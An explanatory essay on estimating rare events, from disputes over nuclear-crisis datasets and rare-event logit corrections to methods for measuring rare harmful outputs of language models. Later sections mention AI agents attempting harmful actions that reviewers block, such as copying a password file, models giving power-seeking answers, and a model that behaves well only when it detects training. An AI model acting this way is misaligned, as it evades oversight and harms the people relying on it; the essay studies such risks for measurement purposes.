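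Sechser and Fuhrmann also objected to dividing a crisis into pairs of states. In the 1961 crisis over the Berlin Wall, the Soviet Union prevailed over the United States, Britain and France. The United States lost despite having far more nuclear weapons, which counts against Kroenig's theory. But the Soviet Union had more than Britain or France, so those two pairings support the theory. Each pairing fills two rows, so a crisis that seems to refute the theory supplies four rows that support it and two that don't. Sechser and Fuhrmann thought this absurd, since Britain and France relied on the American arsenal. When they credited allies with one another's weapons, the effect of superiority disappeared.

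In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* (2013), Kroenig replied that allies should not be treated as a single actor. In the Suez crisis of 1956, Britain and France attacked Egypt without telling the United States, and both the United States and the Soviet Union then pressed them to withdraw. He defended using two rows of data for each pair of states as standard practice, because both sides can achieve their goals in a crisis, or neither can. He added that the pattern is visible without the paired rows. At least one state with the larger arsenal achieved its goals in 11 of the 20 crises (55%), and a state with the smaller arsenal did in 4 (20%). By this rule, however, the Berlin Wall crisis would count in both groups, because the victorious Soviet Union had more weapons than Britain and fewer than the United States.

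Dana Higgins, Connor Huff and Anton Strezhnev, then at Harvard, reran the analysis in *Survivability not Superiority* (2013). They started with an error that Sechser and Fuhrmann had also noticed. Kroenig knew that the two rows for a pairing are not independent, so he used a common remedy, grouping related rows into clusters and computing the standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty) from the clusters. But a faulty variable had sorted the rows into 17 clusters instead of 26. The correct grouping made the standard error 43% larger.

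Kroenig's original p-value, the probability of finding an association at least this strong if superiority made no difference, was 0.003. With the right clusters, it rose to 0.039. The usual correction also understates the error when there are few clusters, and a stricter version gave 0.072, which is above the 0.05 limit that Kroenig had used. Evidence at 0.072 is only a little weaker than evidence at 0.039. It is more worrying that a result from so few crises could change so much before anyone had questioned how Kroenig coded any of the cases.

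Higgins and colleagues then questioned several of the cases in Kroenig's dataset. France had no usable nuclear weapons in 1961, and the dataset lists its arsenal as zero. The director of the CIA told a meeting in May 1967 that there were no nuclear weapons in the Middle East, yet the dataset includes a nuclear crisis between Israel and the Soviet Union that year. In 1964 the United States helped fly Belgian paratroopers into the Congo to rescue hostages, the Soviet Union denounced the operation, and Kroenig coded the result as an American victory in a nuclear crisis. Published estimates ranged from effectively none to 90 weapons for India and from 24 to 90 for Pakistan, so nobody can be sure which side had nuclear superiority in their crises. Kroenig's simplest test was statistically significant only if India was coded as superior.

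Higgins and colleagues found that victory was more consistently associated with a different variable, whether a state could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. They put little weight on this result either because, they noted, states with larger arsenals seldom resembled their opponents in other ways, so any estimate depends heavily on the equation a researcher chooses. Later work has not settled the question, and Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, described the statistical results on nuclear superiority as conflicting.

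### Averages and outliers

Francis Gavin, a historian then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected more broadly that even a flawless version of either study would answer the wrong question. In *What We Do, and Why it Matters* (2014), Gavin wrote that he would happily use statistics to study smoking and cancer, where average effects matter and researchers have far more than 52 or 210 cases. Nuclear crises are rare, complicated and potentially horrific, so he wanted to understand the outliers.

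Gavin's main example was the standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1958 to 1962, which he called the most dangerous nuclear crisis in history. He took little comfort from a theory of nuclear crises that could not explain that standoff, even if it explained lesser confrontations over places like Haiti or El Salvador, where nuclear weapons may have played no part. He doubted that the statistical studies could even describe the standoff properly. Kroenig's list divides those years into three crises, two over Berlin and one over Cuba, while Gavin saw a single confrontation. He expected that historians would each define "nuclear crisis" differently.

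It is also unclear what should count as one observation. If President Kennedy had been forced to decide on October 16, 1962, what to do about the missiles in Cuba, he might have chosen very differently from the way he did on October 27 and 28, after nearly two weeks of learning about his opponent and the danger. The military balance was the same throughout. A dataset that records one balance and one outcome for the crisis leaves out the learning, which may have prevented a war.

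Gavin's last objection was that if fear of nuclear war stops a state from provoking a confrontation, there is no crisis to record, even though this may be the most important effect of nuclear weapons. He also complained that political scientists seldom study why no country has used nuclear weapons since 1945, because statistical methods need outcomes that vary and this one never has.

Fuhrmann, Kroenig and Sechser, all political scientists, disagreed about the data but agreed on the method. In *The Case for Using Statistics to Study Nuclear Security* (2014), they rejected what they saw as Gavin's way of judging a theory by its most important example. They argued that historical research is poorly equipped to establish causes and harder for outsiders to check, whereas anyone can rerun an analysis of a public dataset, as Higgins and colleagues did. They also warned that a lack of evidence in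 an archive does not prove that something had no influence.

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2014) developed this last point. Some scholars think that nuclear weapons coerce merely by existing. If so, leaders might find the danger too obvious to mention in the documents, but a comparison of how states behave with and without nuclear weapons could still reveal its effect. Such comparisons can also overturn beliefs drawn from a few famous crises. Sechser and Fuhrmann thought theirs had done so, because earlier theories had led people to expect nuclear powers to make more effective threats. They accepted that policymakers care about exceptional cases, but asked how anyone could recognise an exception without knowing the rule. If Iran acquired nuclear weapons, for example, a statistical model could help policymakers judge whether it was a typical case.

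Their argument about exceptions is good, but they use "outlier" in a different sense from Gavin's. They mean a case that lies far from the trend, as a statistician would, while Gavin meant one in which the danger was extreme. In Kroenig's data, the Cuban Missile Crisis fits the trend because the side with more weapons won. Both studies examined which side got its way and didn't try to measure how close any crisis came to nuclear war, so a model that predicts the winner can't pick out the crisis that came closest.

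Kroenig conceded that researchers cannot randomly assign nuclear superiority to states to test its effects, but said that an important question deserves the best available answer even if a perfect one is out of reach. Gavin retorted that all three of his critics had used case studies in their earlier work to show how causes operated.

Vipin Narang, a political scientist who also worked with statistics, took a position between the two camps in *The Promise and Limits of Quantitative Methods in Nuclear Studies* (2014). Statisticians had become much stricter about when a correlation is evidence of a cause. Narang expected this to raise the standing of historical work on nuclear weapons, because few nuclear datasets could meet the new standards. Gavin quotes him as calling qualitative methods "much better suited to identifying and teasing out causal mechanisms" in this field. On this view, statistics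 can show whether a pattern exists, and research on individual crises has to explain it.

### The crises that never enter the data

Gavin's point about missing crises applies even to a perfectly coded dataset. The missing crises are an example of a selection effect, in which the process that produces the outcome also determines which cases researchers see. Leaders consider how a threat is likely to end when they choose whether to make it.

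Suppose two states each want concessions in 100 disputes. State A has nuclear weapons and state B doesn't. Some of their neighbours give in quietly because they expect to lose, and only the stubborn ones wait for a public threat.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 100 | 100 |
| Neighbour gives in before any threat | 60 | 20 |
| Public threats | 40 | 80 |
| Threats that succeed | 8 | 16 |
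| Success rate in a dataset of threats | 20% | 20% |
| Disputes in which the state gets its way | 68 | 36 |

A researcher who studies public threats would conclude that nuclear weapons make no difference, although state A gets what it wants nearly twice as often. The numbers are invented, and different ones could reverse the bias.

This might explain a result that made Kroenig (2013) distrust Sechser's dataset. In 10 of 29 statistical models in the online appendix, states with nuclear weapons were significantly less likely to make successful threats than states without them. Kroenig called the results "bizarre" and thought the data must be at fault. Sechser and Fuhrmann answered that researchers should judge data by how they were collected, not by whether they like the results. The result would not be strange if weak states made threats only when they had an unusually good chance of success.

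Sechser and Fuhrmann did test for selection, with a two-step model that first estimates which states make threats and then which threats succeed. Such a model needs a variable that affects the first step but not the second. They used whether the year was after 1945, as the political scientist Alexandre Debs explained in 2014. This works only if the postwar world changed how often states made threats but not how often the threats worked, which is hard to believe because the period also brought the United Nations, the Cold War alliances and the end of the European empires. Debs thought this kind of check missed the point, because the main political question is when and why leaders choose to make threats.

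More than a decade later, Downes and Glaser (2026) argued in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that both sides had been misled for this reason. They distinguish threats that grow out of a crisis from threats that take the target by surprise. In a developing crisis, a state that expects to lose can back out early. The remaining states are well matched in strength and commitment, so their arsenals don't predict the winner, and the result depends on the signals they send during the crisis. A target surprised by a threat has had no chance to back out. If Downes and Glaser are right, we shouldn't use one success rate for both kinds of threat.

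### Did deterrence work 31 times?

The argument over coding is older than these datasets. In *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984), Paul Huth and Bruce Russett listed 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which one state threatened another and a third tried to prevent an attack by threatening to intervene. They judged that deterrence succeeded in 31 (57%).

Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reexamined the same 54 cases in *Deterrence: The Elusive Dependent Variable* (1990) and accepted only 10 as genuine examples of what Huth and Russett said they were studying. In most of the rest, they found no good evidence that the supposed attacker had seriously meant to attack. If the attacker had no such intention, the peace that followed was not a success for deterrence. Huth and Russett replied the same year, in *Testing Deterrence Theory*, that their critics had misunderstood the theory and misjudged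 the cases, and they defended their list, which had by then grown to 58.

Having 10 cases instead of 54 makes any base rate much less certain. With 54 cases, a success rate of 57% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. With 10 cases and the same rate, the margin would be about 31 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from roughly a quarter to nearly nine tenths. There is also no reason to think the 10 would have the same rate, because peace was likely anyway in the cases that Lebow and Stein removed on grounds of intent.

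Better archives could settle some of these cases, but probably not all. To call deterrence a success, a researcher has to know what the other state would have done without the threat, and its leaders may not have known themselves. Huth and Russett preferred signs that other researchers could check, such as an open threat of force. These signs make the coding more consistent, but they also include bluffs. Lebow and Stein's stricter test excludes bluffs but relies more on each researcher's interpretation of the history.

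The Cuban Missile Crisis is similarly ambiguous. Kroenig asked whether it was a case of deterrence or compellence, and the answer depends on whether the status quo is the situation just before the Soviet Union placed its missiles or just after. He argued that if scholars can't agree on how to classify the nuclear crisis they know best, they are unlikely to do better with the others.

### Four kinds of nuclear crisis

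One response to such differences is to sort crises into types before comparing them, as Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald proposed in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019). They were not surprised that earlier studies had found nuclear weapons to have no effect, a limited effect or a large one, because researchers had analyzed crises with different logics together, and the mixture changed with each researcher's coding and choice of cases.

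The type of crisis depends on whether either side has strong reasons to use nuclear weapons first and whether the leaders can control escalation. A side might have such reasons if it could destroy the other's arsenal or fears losing its own.

| | Leaders can control escalation | Leaders can't fully control escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong reasons to use nuclear weapons first | Staircase | Firestorm |
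| Weak reasons to use nuclear weapons first | Stability–instability | Brinkmanship |

In a staircase crisis, leaders deliberately climb from one level of violence to the next, and an advantage at the higher levels gives a state leverage. In a stability–instability crisis, nuclear war is so unlikely that both sides feel free to fight on a small scale. A brinkmanship crisis resembles Kroenig's model. Neither side wants to use nuclear weapons, but events may slip out of control, and the side that tolerates more risk has the advantage. A firestorm crisis combines the dangers of deliberate escalation and loss of control. The size of a state's arsenal might therefore matter a lot in some crises and hardly at all in others, in which case an average over all of them would not describe any one type well.

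In the 2019 exchange *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis*, Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long disputed how Bell and Macdonald had coded crises. Crises in general are hard to code. A researcher deciding whether a state had reasons to strike first needs to know what its leaders believed about both arsenals, which is usually secret, and deciding whether the leaders were in control means judging the chance of an accident that did not occur. These judgments are at least as hard as deciding who won, and they come close to judging how likely nuclear war was, which the types should help to estimate.

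Dividing twenty crises among four types also leaves about five for each. Partial pooling, which uses data from the other types to inform the estimate for each one, could help a little, but with five cases the answer would depend mostly on how similar the researcher assumed the types to be. The framework is more useful for deciding what to look for in a new crisis than for calculating a rate.

### What collections of AI incidents leave out

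A collection of AI incidents has the same difficulties. Most entries will be minor, because minor failures are more common, so an average over them describes the typical incident and may be a poor guide to a system that can act on its own in a power grid or a weapons programme. Collecting more incidents doesn't solve this if nearly all of them involve faulty chatbots, just as more confrontations like the one over the Congo would not have explained the Cuban Missile Crisis.

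Incident counts will mostly leave out prevented failures, and the omissions won't be random. Suppose that an AI agent that handles payments attempts something harmful 100 times a year, and human reviewers stop 95 of the attempts. A second agent sorts photographs and makes five harmful mistakes a year, with nobody checking its work. Each agent adds five incidents to the count. But if the reviewers are overworked one month, the first agent can cause up to 20 times as many incidents as the second. People tend to watch a system more closely the more dangerous they think it is, so incident counts can understate the danger where it is greatest. A developer that tests a model and decides not to release it adds no incidents.

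Companies could report the failures they stopped, along with how many times the system ran. This would fill in much of what is missing, but it would also revive the argument between Huth and Russett and their critics. If a reviewer blocks an agent's attempt to copy a password file, whether that was a prevented catastrophe or a harmless oddity depends on what the agent would have done next. Developers have a motive to count it as a catastrophe when they want credit for their safeguards, and as an oddity when they want to reassure the public. Such reports would be more useful to researchers if the coding rules were set before anyone knew the results and two people coded each report separately. Researchers could then recompute the estimate under every reasonable coding, as Higgins and colleagues did. If the rate of serious failures changes tenfold depending on who does the coding, forecasters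 should use the whole range.

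## How do rare-event corrections work, and where do they stop?

Even if researchers agreed on how to code every war and which cases belong together, rarity alone could still distort their estimates. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, King and Zeng (2001) assembled a table with a row for every pair of states in every year since the Second World War. The two states were at war in 1,042 of the 303,814 rows, or 0.34%. With data like these, the usual statistical method tends to underestimate the probability of war, and researchers spend nearly all their effort collecting data on states at peace with each other. King and Zeng offered a remedy for each problem and showed how to combine them.

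### Why few events mean low estimates

The usual method is the logit model, which also figured in the dispute over pooling. Software fits its intercept and slopes by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the recorded history as probable as possible. The fitted values come very close to the true ones when there are plenty of events, but tend to err in one direction when there are only a few.

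In a simple case, the only variable is the hostility between two states, and wars are more common when it is high. If the table contains thousands of peaceful pairs but only five wars, it shows clearly how hostile two states can be while staying at peace, but gives a poor idea of how little hostility can lead to war. The least hostile of the five warring pairs will usually be more hostile than the least hostile pair that could go to war, just as the lowest of five rolls of a hundred-sided die is about 17 on average, although the die can land on 1. The fitted equation therefore sets the boundary between peace and war at too high a level of hostility and underestimates the risk for moderately hostile pairs.

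### Keeping every war and a little of the peace

Most of the 303,814 rows add almost no information, because they record peace between states that were never likely to fight. In a logit, each row contributes information in proportion to π(1 − π), where π is the row's probability of war. A row with a 10% risk contributes 0.09, while a row with a 0.1% risk contributes 0.001, about ninety times less. Wars tend to happen in rows with higher estimated risks, so one more war adds far more information than one more year of peace.

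King and Zeng therefore advised researchers to collect every war and only a small random sample of peaceful rows. Epidemiologists call this a case-control design. To study an uncommon disease, they compare people who have it with a sample of people who don't, instead of following a whole population until some fall ill. Once a dataset has two to five times as many peaceful rows as wars, more peaceful rows add little information. Researchers who add a variable to an existing dataset this way can save about 99% of the costs that depend on the number of rows. They could spend the savings on variables that nobody could code 300,000 times, such as what each side's leaders believed about the other.

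Sampling by outcome changes all the odds by the same factor. Suppose that hostile neighbours have one war for every 200 peaceful years, and distant states have one for every 10,000. A researcher who keeps every war and one peaceful row in 100 will find odds of 1 to 2 among the neighbours and 1 to 100 among the distant states. Both are 100 times too high, but the neighbours' odds are still 50 times those of the distant states. The slopes of a logit describe ratios like this one, so they stay the same. The factor of 100 affects only the intercept, which sets the overall level of risk.

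The remedy is to subtract that factor, in logarithms, from the intercept:

corrected intercept = estimated intercept − ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))]

Here τ is the true share of events in the population, and ȳ is their share in the sample. Suppose war occurs in 0.3% of all rows and the researcher has collected equal numbers of wars and peaceful rows, so τ = 0.003 and ȳ = 0.5. Then (1 − τ)/τ is 332, ȳ/(1 − ȳ) is 1, and the amount to subtract is ln 332, or 5.81. If the uncorrected equation gives a pair a 50% chance of war, the correction lowers its log-odds from 0 to −5.81, which is a probability of 0.3%. It also lowers an uncorrected 90% to 2.6% and an uncorrected 99% to 23%.

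Another method weights the rows instead of adjusting the intercept, so that each war counts as τ/ȳ = 0.006 of a row and each peaceful row as 1.994. Weighting works better when the equation has the wrong form, which is common in social science. But the usual formula gives badly wrong margins of error for weighted estimates, so King and Zeng used a different one.

Both versions require choosing rows only by their outcome. Comparing a hospital's liver cancer patients with a random sample of healthy Americans breaks this rule, because the patients were also selected for having sought care, found a specialist and taken the right test. War researchers can usually follow the rule, since they have a list of all the pairs and can sample from it at random. Comparing published AI incidents with a random sample of ordinary AI use would break it, because incidents become public only when somebody notices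 and reports them.

### Correcting for too few events

Even with every row in the table, maximum likelihood leaves the estimates too low when events are few. Statisticians had worked out the size of this bias before King and Zeng, who applied the result to rare events and extended it to weighted data. Without weights, the estimated bias in the coefficients is

bias = (X′WX)⁻¹ X′Wξ, with ξᵢ = Qᵢᵢ(π̂ᵢ − 0.5)

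X is the table of variables, π̂ᵢ is the estimated probability for row i, W gives that row a weight of π̂ᵢ(1 − π̂ᵢ), and Qᵢᵢ measures how uncertain the row's estimated log-odds are. When events are rare, nearly every π̂ᵢ is below 0.5, so nearly every ξᵢ is negative. Researchers can compute the bias by running one extra regression, then subtract it from their estimates. The subtraction also makes the estimates vary less from one dataset to another.

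A simpler case makes the formula easier to follow. With one variable whose slope is already known, the bias in the intercept is roughly

(π̄ − 0.5) / (n π̄ (1 − π̄))

where n is the number of rows and π̄ is the average probability of an event. If n is 1,000 and π̄ is 0.003, the result is −0.166, which makes the estimated odds about 15% too low. If n is 100,000, the odds are only about 0.2% too low. When π̄ is small, the expression is close to −0.5 divided by nπ̄, the expected number of events. The bias therefore depends on the count of events, three in the small table and 300 in the large one, and the number of peaceful rows hardly matters.

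There is a further problem in turning the coefficients into a probability. The usual practice is to plug in the best estimates as if they were certain, but uncertainty about a rare event isn't symmetrical. Suppose that the estimated probability is 0.3%, and that the true log-odds are equally likely to be one unit higher or one unit lower. The probability is then either 0.81% or 0.11%, and the average of the two is 0.46%. King and Zeng approximate this average by adding a term to the estimate:

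Pr(Y = 1) ≈ π̃ + (0.5 − π̃) π̃ (1 − π̃) V

where π̃ is the probability from the bias-corrected coefficients and V is the variance of the estimated log-odds. In the example V is 1, so the formula gives 0.0030 + 0.0015, or 0.45%.

Subtracting the extra term would give an estimate that is nearly right on average across repeated datasets. Adding it makes the average slightly too high but the typical error smaller, so King and Zeng recommended adding it in almost all cases. They thought subtracting it could be useful when someone plans to combine many small studies, because combining them would cancel out random errors but not a shared bias.

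### How much difference the corrections make

King and Zeng used simulated data here because the true probabilities are known in a simulation. Their applications to real conflicts are in a companion article. They created datasets of various sizes, estimated the relative risk between a case with a high value of the variable and one with a low value, and compared the ordinary logit with their corrected version. In the table below, the number of events is the number of rows in the dataset multiplied by the share of events.

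| Rows | Share of events | Events | Gap between the two relative risks (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.1% | about 6 | 332 |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 11 | 173 |
| 500 | 2.8% | 14 | 128 |
| 2,000 | 1.1% | 22 | 78 |
| 1,000 | 2.8% | 28 | 63 |
| 20,000 | 0.15% | 30 | 54 |
| 2,000 | 2.8% | 56 | 28 |

The gap shrinks steadily as the number of events rises, whatever the size of the dataset, and doubling the events roughly halves it. It is hardly smaller with 30 events in 20,000 rows than with 28 events in 1,000 rows.

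King and Zeng considered these gaps very large because most of the relative risks in one extensive study of conflict were changes of less than 25%. This comparison probably overstates the problem. In the simulations, moving from the low value to the high one increased the risk about sevenfold, or by some 600%, so a gap of 128 points is about a fifth of the effect. The gap would probably be smaller in a study of weaker effects. The corrections also moved the predicted probabilities by up to about four percentage points in the datasets with the fewest events. That could matter a great deal, since an increase of only 0.1 points across 300,000 pairs of states would mean about 300 more wars.

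### Where the corrections stop

Many researchers concluded from King and Zeng's article that they couldn't use an ordinary logit when events were a small percentage of their data. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, explained that the problem is a small number of events, not a small percentage. An ordinary logit is a problem with 20 events in 1,000 cases but not with 2,000 in 100,000, though both are 2 percent. Even in 100,000 cases, 20 events may leave substantial bias. Allison recommended a correction by the statistician David Firth, which is similar to King and Zeng's and more widely available in commercial software. King and Zeng had found that the two methods nearly always gave answers within half a percent of each other.

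A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten events for each coefficient in the equation. Allison told a student whose thesis had 214 cases and two events that "you really can't do anything useful". A correction can remove bias from the estimates, but it can't supply the information that a few more events would provide.

Rare-event corrections also can't repair rows that misdescribe the events. Poast (2017), in *(Mis)Using Dyadic Data to Analyze Multilateral Events*, used simulations to show that splitting an event with many participants, such as a major war or a large alliance, into pairs of states produces substantial bias. An alliance of five countries is one decision by five governments, but splitting it into pairs turns it into ten decisions by two governments each. Poast's solution makes each row a possible group of states instead of a pair, and it uses King and Zeng's sampling scheme.

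The 124 states of 1965 form more than 310,000 groups of three and more than nine million groups of four, too many for anyone to code variables for them all. But a researcher can keep every group that formed an alliance, draw a small random sample of the groups that didn't, and correct the intercept afterwards. The true share of groups that formed an alliance, τ, is easy to calculate because the number of possible groups follows from simple arithmetic.

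With no events, there is no finite estimate to correct, because the best-fitting intercept is minus infinity, as it was for the pairs of states that never fought. In the intercept correction, τ and ȳ are both zero, so the formula divides by zero. Firth's method would still return a finite number, but King and Zeng point out that it is equivalent to assuming a particular prior, and with no events the estimate depends heavily on that prior. The next section covers such priors.

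A forecaster of AI catastrophe could avoid the division by zero by assuming a value for τ, but that assumption would then determine the answer. In the worked example, the uncorrected 50% became 0.3% only because τ was 0.3%, and would have become 3% if τ had been 3%. The intercept correction restores a known base rate that the equation has lost. King and Zeng could use it for war because anyone can count the wars and the pairs of states.

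### Making a rare output common

Developers of AI models have an advantage over historians because they can rerun a model as often as they can afford. If a model does something harmful once in a billion runs, that frequency is real and in principle measurable. But measuring it to within 10% would take about 100 billion runs, according to Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate such frequencies from far fewer runs.

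One approach, importance sampling, resembles the case-control design. The researcher deliberately makes the rare output common, then undoes the distortion using a known ratio. If p(y) is the probability that the original model produces output y, and q(y) is the probability that an altered version does, the estimate from N runs of the altered version is

(1/N) × the sum of p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ) over the runs in which the event occurred

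Suppose the original model produces a certain sentence once in a million runs, and the altered version produces it half the time. In 128 runs of the altered version, the sentence appears about 64 times. Each appearance counts as 0.000001/0.5, or two millionths, so the estimate is 64 × 0.000002/128, which is one in a million.

This becomes harder when the event can happen in more than one way. Suppose two different sentences both count as the event, and the original model produces each one once in two million runs. The altered version produces sentence A half the time and sentence B once in 10,000 runs. About 99% of the time, a sample of 128 runs will contain no B, and the estimate will be about half the true value, with no sign that anything is missing. In the other 1% of samples, B will appear and be weighted so heavily that the estimate is about 40 times too high. A good altered version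 has to make every way the event can happen more common by a similar factor, and researchers seldom know all the ways.

Another approach is to measure how close each test came to producing the event, then extrapolate. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, an early study of rare outputs, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried both approaches on very small models. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from small tests to larger numbers of user queries. Yang and colleagues used importance sampling.

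| | Wu and Hilton | Jones and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Three tiny models | Claude models from 2024 | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 |
| Behaviour | Choosing one particular word | Giving dangerous information, or choosing a misaligned answer such as seeking power | Producing particular words, or text that a classifier rates as profane |
| Cases tested | 256 words for each of eight kinds of input | 19 dangerous substances, plus multiple-choice questions | 319 events |
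| Test size for an estimate | 65,536 runs | 100 to 1,000 queries | 128 runs, after tens of thousands to train the altered model |
| Range of the estimate | From 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion | 10,000 to 90,000 queries, or 500,000 for overall risk | Down to 1 in a billion |
| Error | Reported only as a score | Within a factor of ten 72% of the time | For the rarest events on GPT-2, 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15 |

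### How good the estimates were

Wu and Hilton estimated the true probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times. A word with a probability of one in a billion turns up only about four times in that many runs, so the estimate could easily be off by half. Searching for inputs that produced the word worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both beat simply counting. Wu and Hilton still expected searching to fail in some cases. For example, if a model scrambled its input with a cryptographic function, nobody could find an input that gave a particular output, but the probability of that output would be easy to calculate by treating the result as random.

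Their score doesn't translate into a simple margin of error, and it penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. The penalty is 6.7 points for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Because of this infinite penalty, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results before scoring them, using a formula they had fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, objected that nobody would have the true probabilities in real use. On the same test, they found that searching often returned exactly zero for the rarest words because it never found an input that produced them.

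Parulekar and Liu devised a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also tried splitting the rare event into stages, so that a chance of one in a billion becomes, for example, nine successive chances of one in ten. Their method generally did better when the score treated both kinds of error alike. When the score penalized underestimates heavily, an older method of Wu and Hilton's could do better because it tended to overestimate. The best method depends partly on how harmful each kind of error would be.

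Jones and colleagues observed that a query that seems harmless may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. They measured this chance for each test query and fitted a line to the ten highest values to predict how the highest value would grow with the number of queries. In their formula, if p is the chance for the worst query, −ln p shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a chance of 0.1% and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of 1%. Then −ln p has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. Two more falls of a third give chances of about 5% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 13% for the worst of 100,000.

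Jones and colleagues' method did better than a simpler curve they fitted to all the queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the method was within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Its forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler curve. However, the average error across all these forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the table's figure of 72% within a factor of ten covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were minute, so these errors might not matter in practice, but a developer wouldn't know in advance which forecasts were badly wrong.

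The forecasts also covered only growth in the number of queries from the same source as the test queries, whereas real users find new uses for a model and attackers change their methods when one fails. The largest jump was about three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues note that models answer billions of queries a day, and they think the line would extend that far. A later section discusses the same kind of extrapolation for deaths in war, which has a longer record and has been debated for longer.

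Yang and colleagues trained a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for straying too far from the original that is meant to stop the copy from settling on one easy route to the event. They tested the method on events whose true probability they could calculate precisely from the original model's predictions for each next word. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, in texts 50 words or word fragments long, they needed about 1,100 runs to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability. Simple counting would have needed about 92 million. Even including the training of the copy, their method used more than 800 times less computation.

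The advantage shrank as the task became more complicated. For an event that required three words in any order and happened about four times in a million runs, the method used one-eleventh as much compute as counting. For a similar event that happened about once in 150 runs, it used nearly 150 times as much, because training took far more compute than counting. It also needed more runs on the larger model, Gemma-2, which is still much smaller than the models companies now sell. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that realistic failures are harder to test because nobody knows their true probabilities. They also warn that their checks on the altered copy can't reveal a route to the event that the copy never takes.

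### Why a rate of bad outputs is not a probability of catastrophe

Suppose these methods worked perfectly, and a developer learned that its model produces a certain dangerous output once in a billion runs. If people ran the model a billion times a day, the output would appear about once a day. For it to cause a catastrophe, somebody or something has to act on it, the safeguards have to fail, and the damage has to spread. If each dangerous output had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a catastrophe, the risk over a year would be about 0.04%. If the chance were one in a thousand, the risk would be about 31%. The measured rate is the same in both cases, and testing the model on its own can't show which is closer to the truth.

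This calculation also assumes that the failures are independent. Copies of one model share weaknesses, so an unusual input that suddenly became common could set off thousands of failures on the same day. The average rate over a year might be the same, but the danger would be much greater because a thousand failures at once could overwhelm reviewers who would have caught one a day.

The rate applies only to one model, one kind of input and one definition of failure. A new version of the model needs a new measurement, and no measurement covers a failure that nobody has defined. Wu and Hilton also raise the possibility that a model might look for clues about whether it is in training or in real use, and behave well only in training. They suggest testing such a model on a range of inputs wide enough to include anything it might meet in use. That would require a definition of catastrophe so strict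 that the model couldn't trigger it by accident, and their own tests covered only single words.

Despite these limits, a forecaster who splits a catastrophe into steps can use the measurements to replace a guess about one step with a number that others can check. A developer can also use them to compare two versions of a model, or to see whether a safeguard has lowered the rate. But the forecaster also has to estimate the chance that a dangerous output leads to mass deaths, and there are no events to count for that step.

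## What can be inferred when the count is zero?

In the 81 years from 1946 to 2026, no country used a nuclear weapon in war. The observed frequency is zero, but few people would conclude that next year's risk is zero. Doctors face the same difficulty when a new operation has had no failures, and medical statisticians popularised the simplest way to deal with it.

### The rule of three

In the early 1990s some surgeons were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that if a complication has not occurred in n patients, its risk could still be as high as about 3/n. For 81 years without nuclear use, this "rule of three" gives an upper limit on the annual risk of 3/81, or 3.7%.

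The number three comes from calculating how likely the record would be at different levels of risk. If the risk is p every year, the chance of 81 years in a row without an event is (1 − p)⁸¹. That is 44% when p is 1%, about 5% when p is 3.7%, and one in 5,000 when p is 10%. Statisticians usually use 5% as the cutoff. For n years, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, which is about 3/n because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. The approximation is good when n is above 30.

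The limit is not an estimate, because any smaller risk fits the record better. Suppose an established contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives the new agent a limit of 1.8%, which is 12 times the old agent's risk. A hospital that mistook the limit for an estimate would reject the new agent even though it has caused no serious reactions.

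### Laplace and Jeffreys

To get an estimate, a forecaster needs a starting belief about p. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how sure we can be that the sun will rise tomorrow, started by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability of n event-free trials, averaged over all those values, is

∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

The probability of n + m event-free trials is likewise 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m trials will also be quiet, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one event:

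P(event in the next m trials) = m/(n + m + 1)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, the probability of an event in the next trial is 1/(n + 2) after n trials without one. After 81 years without an event, the probability for the next year is 1/83, or 1.2%.

The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a different starting belief, which puts more weight on values of p close to 0 or 1. After n trials without the event, it gives a probability of 0.5/(n + 1) for the next trial, or 0.6% after 81 years. The table also applies the three methods to Kroenig's 20 nuclear crises.

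| | Next year, after 81 years | Next ten years | Next crisis, after 20 crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three (upper limit) | 3.7% | 31% | 15% |
| Laplace | 1.2% | 11% | 4.5% |
| Jeffreys | 0.6% | 5.6% | 2.4% |

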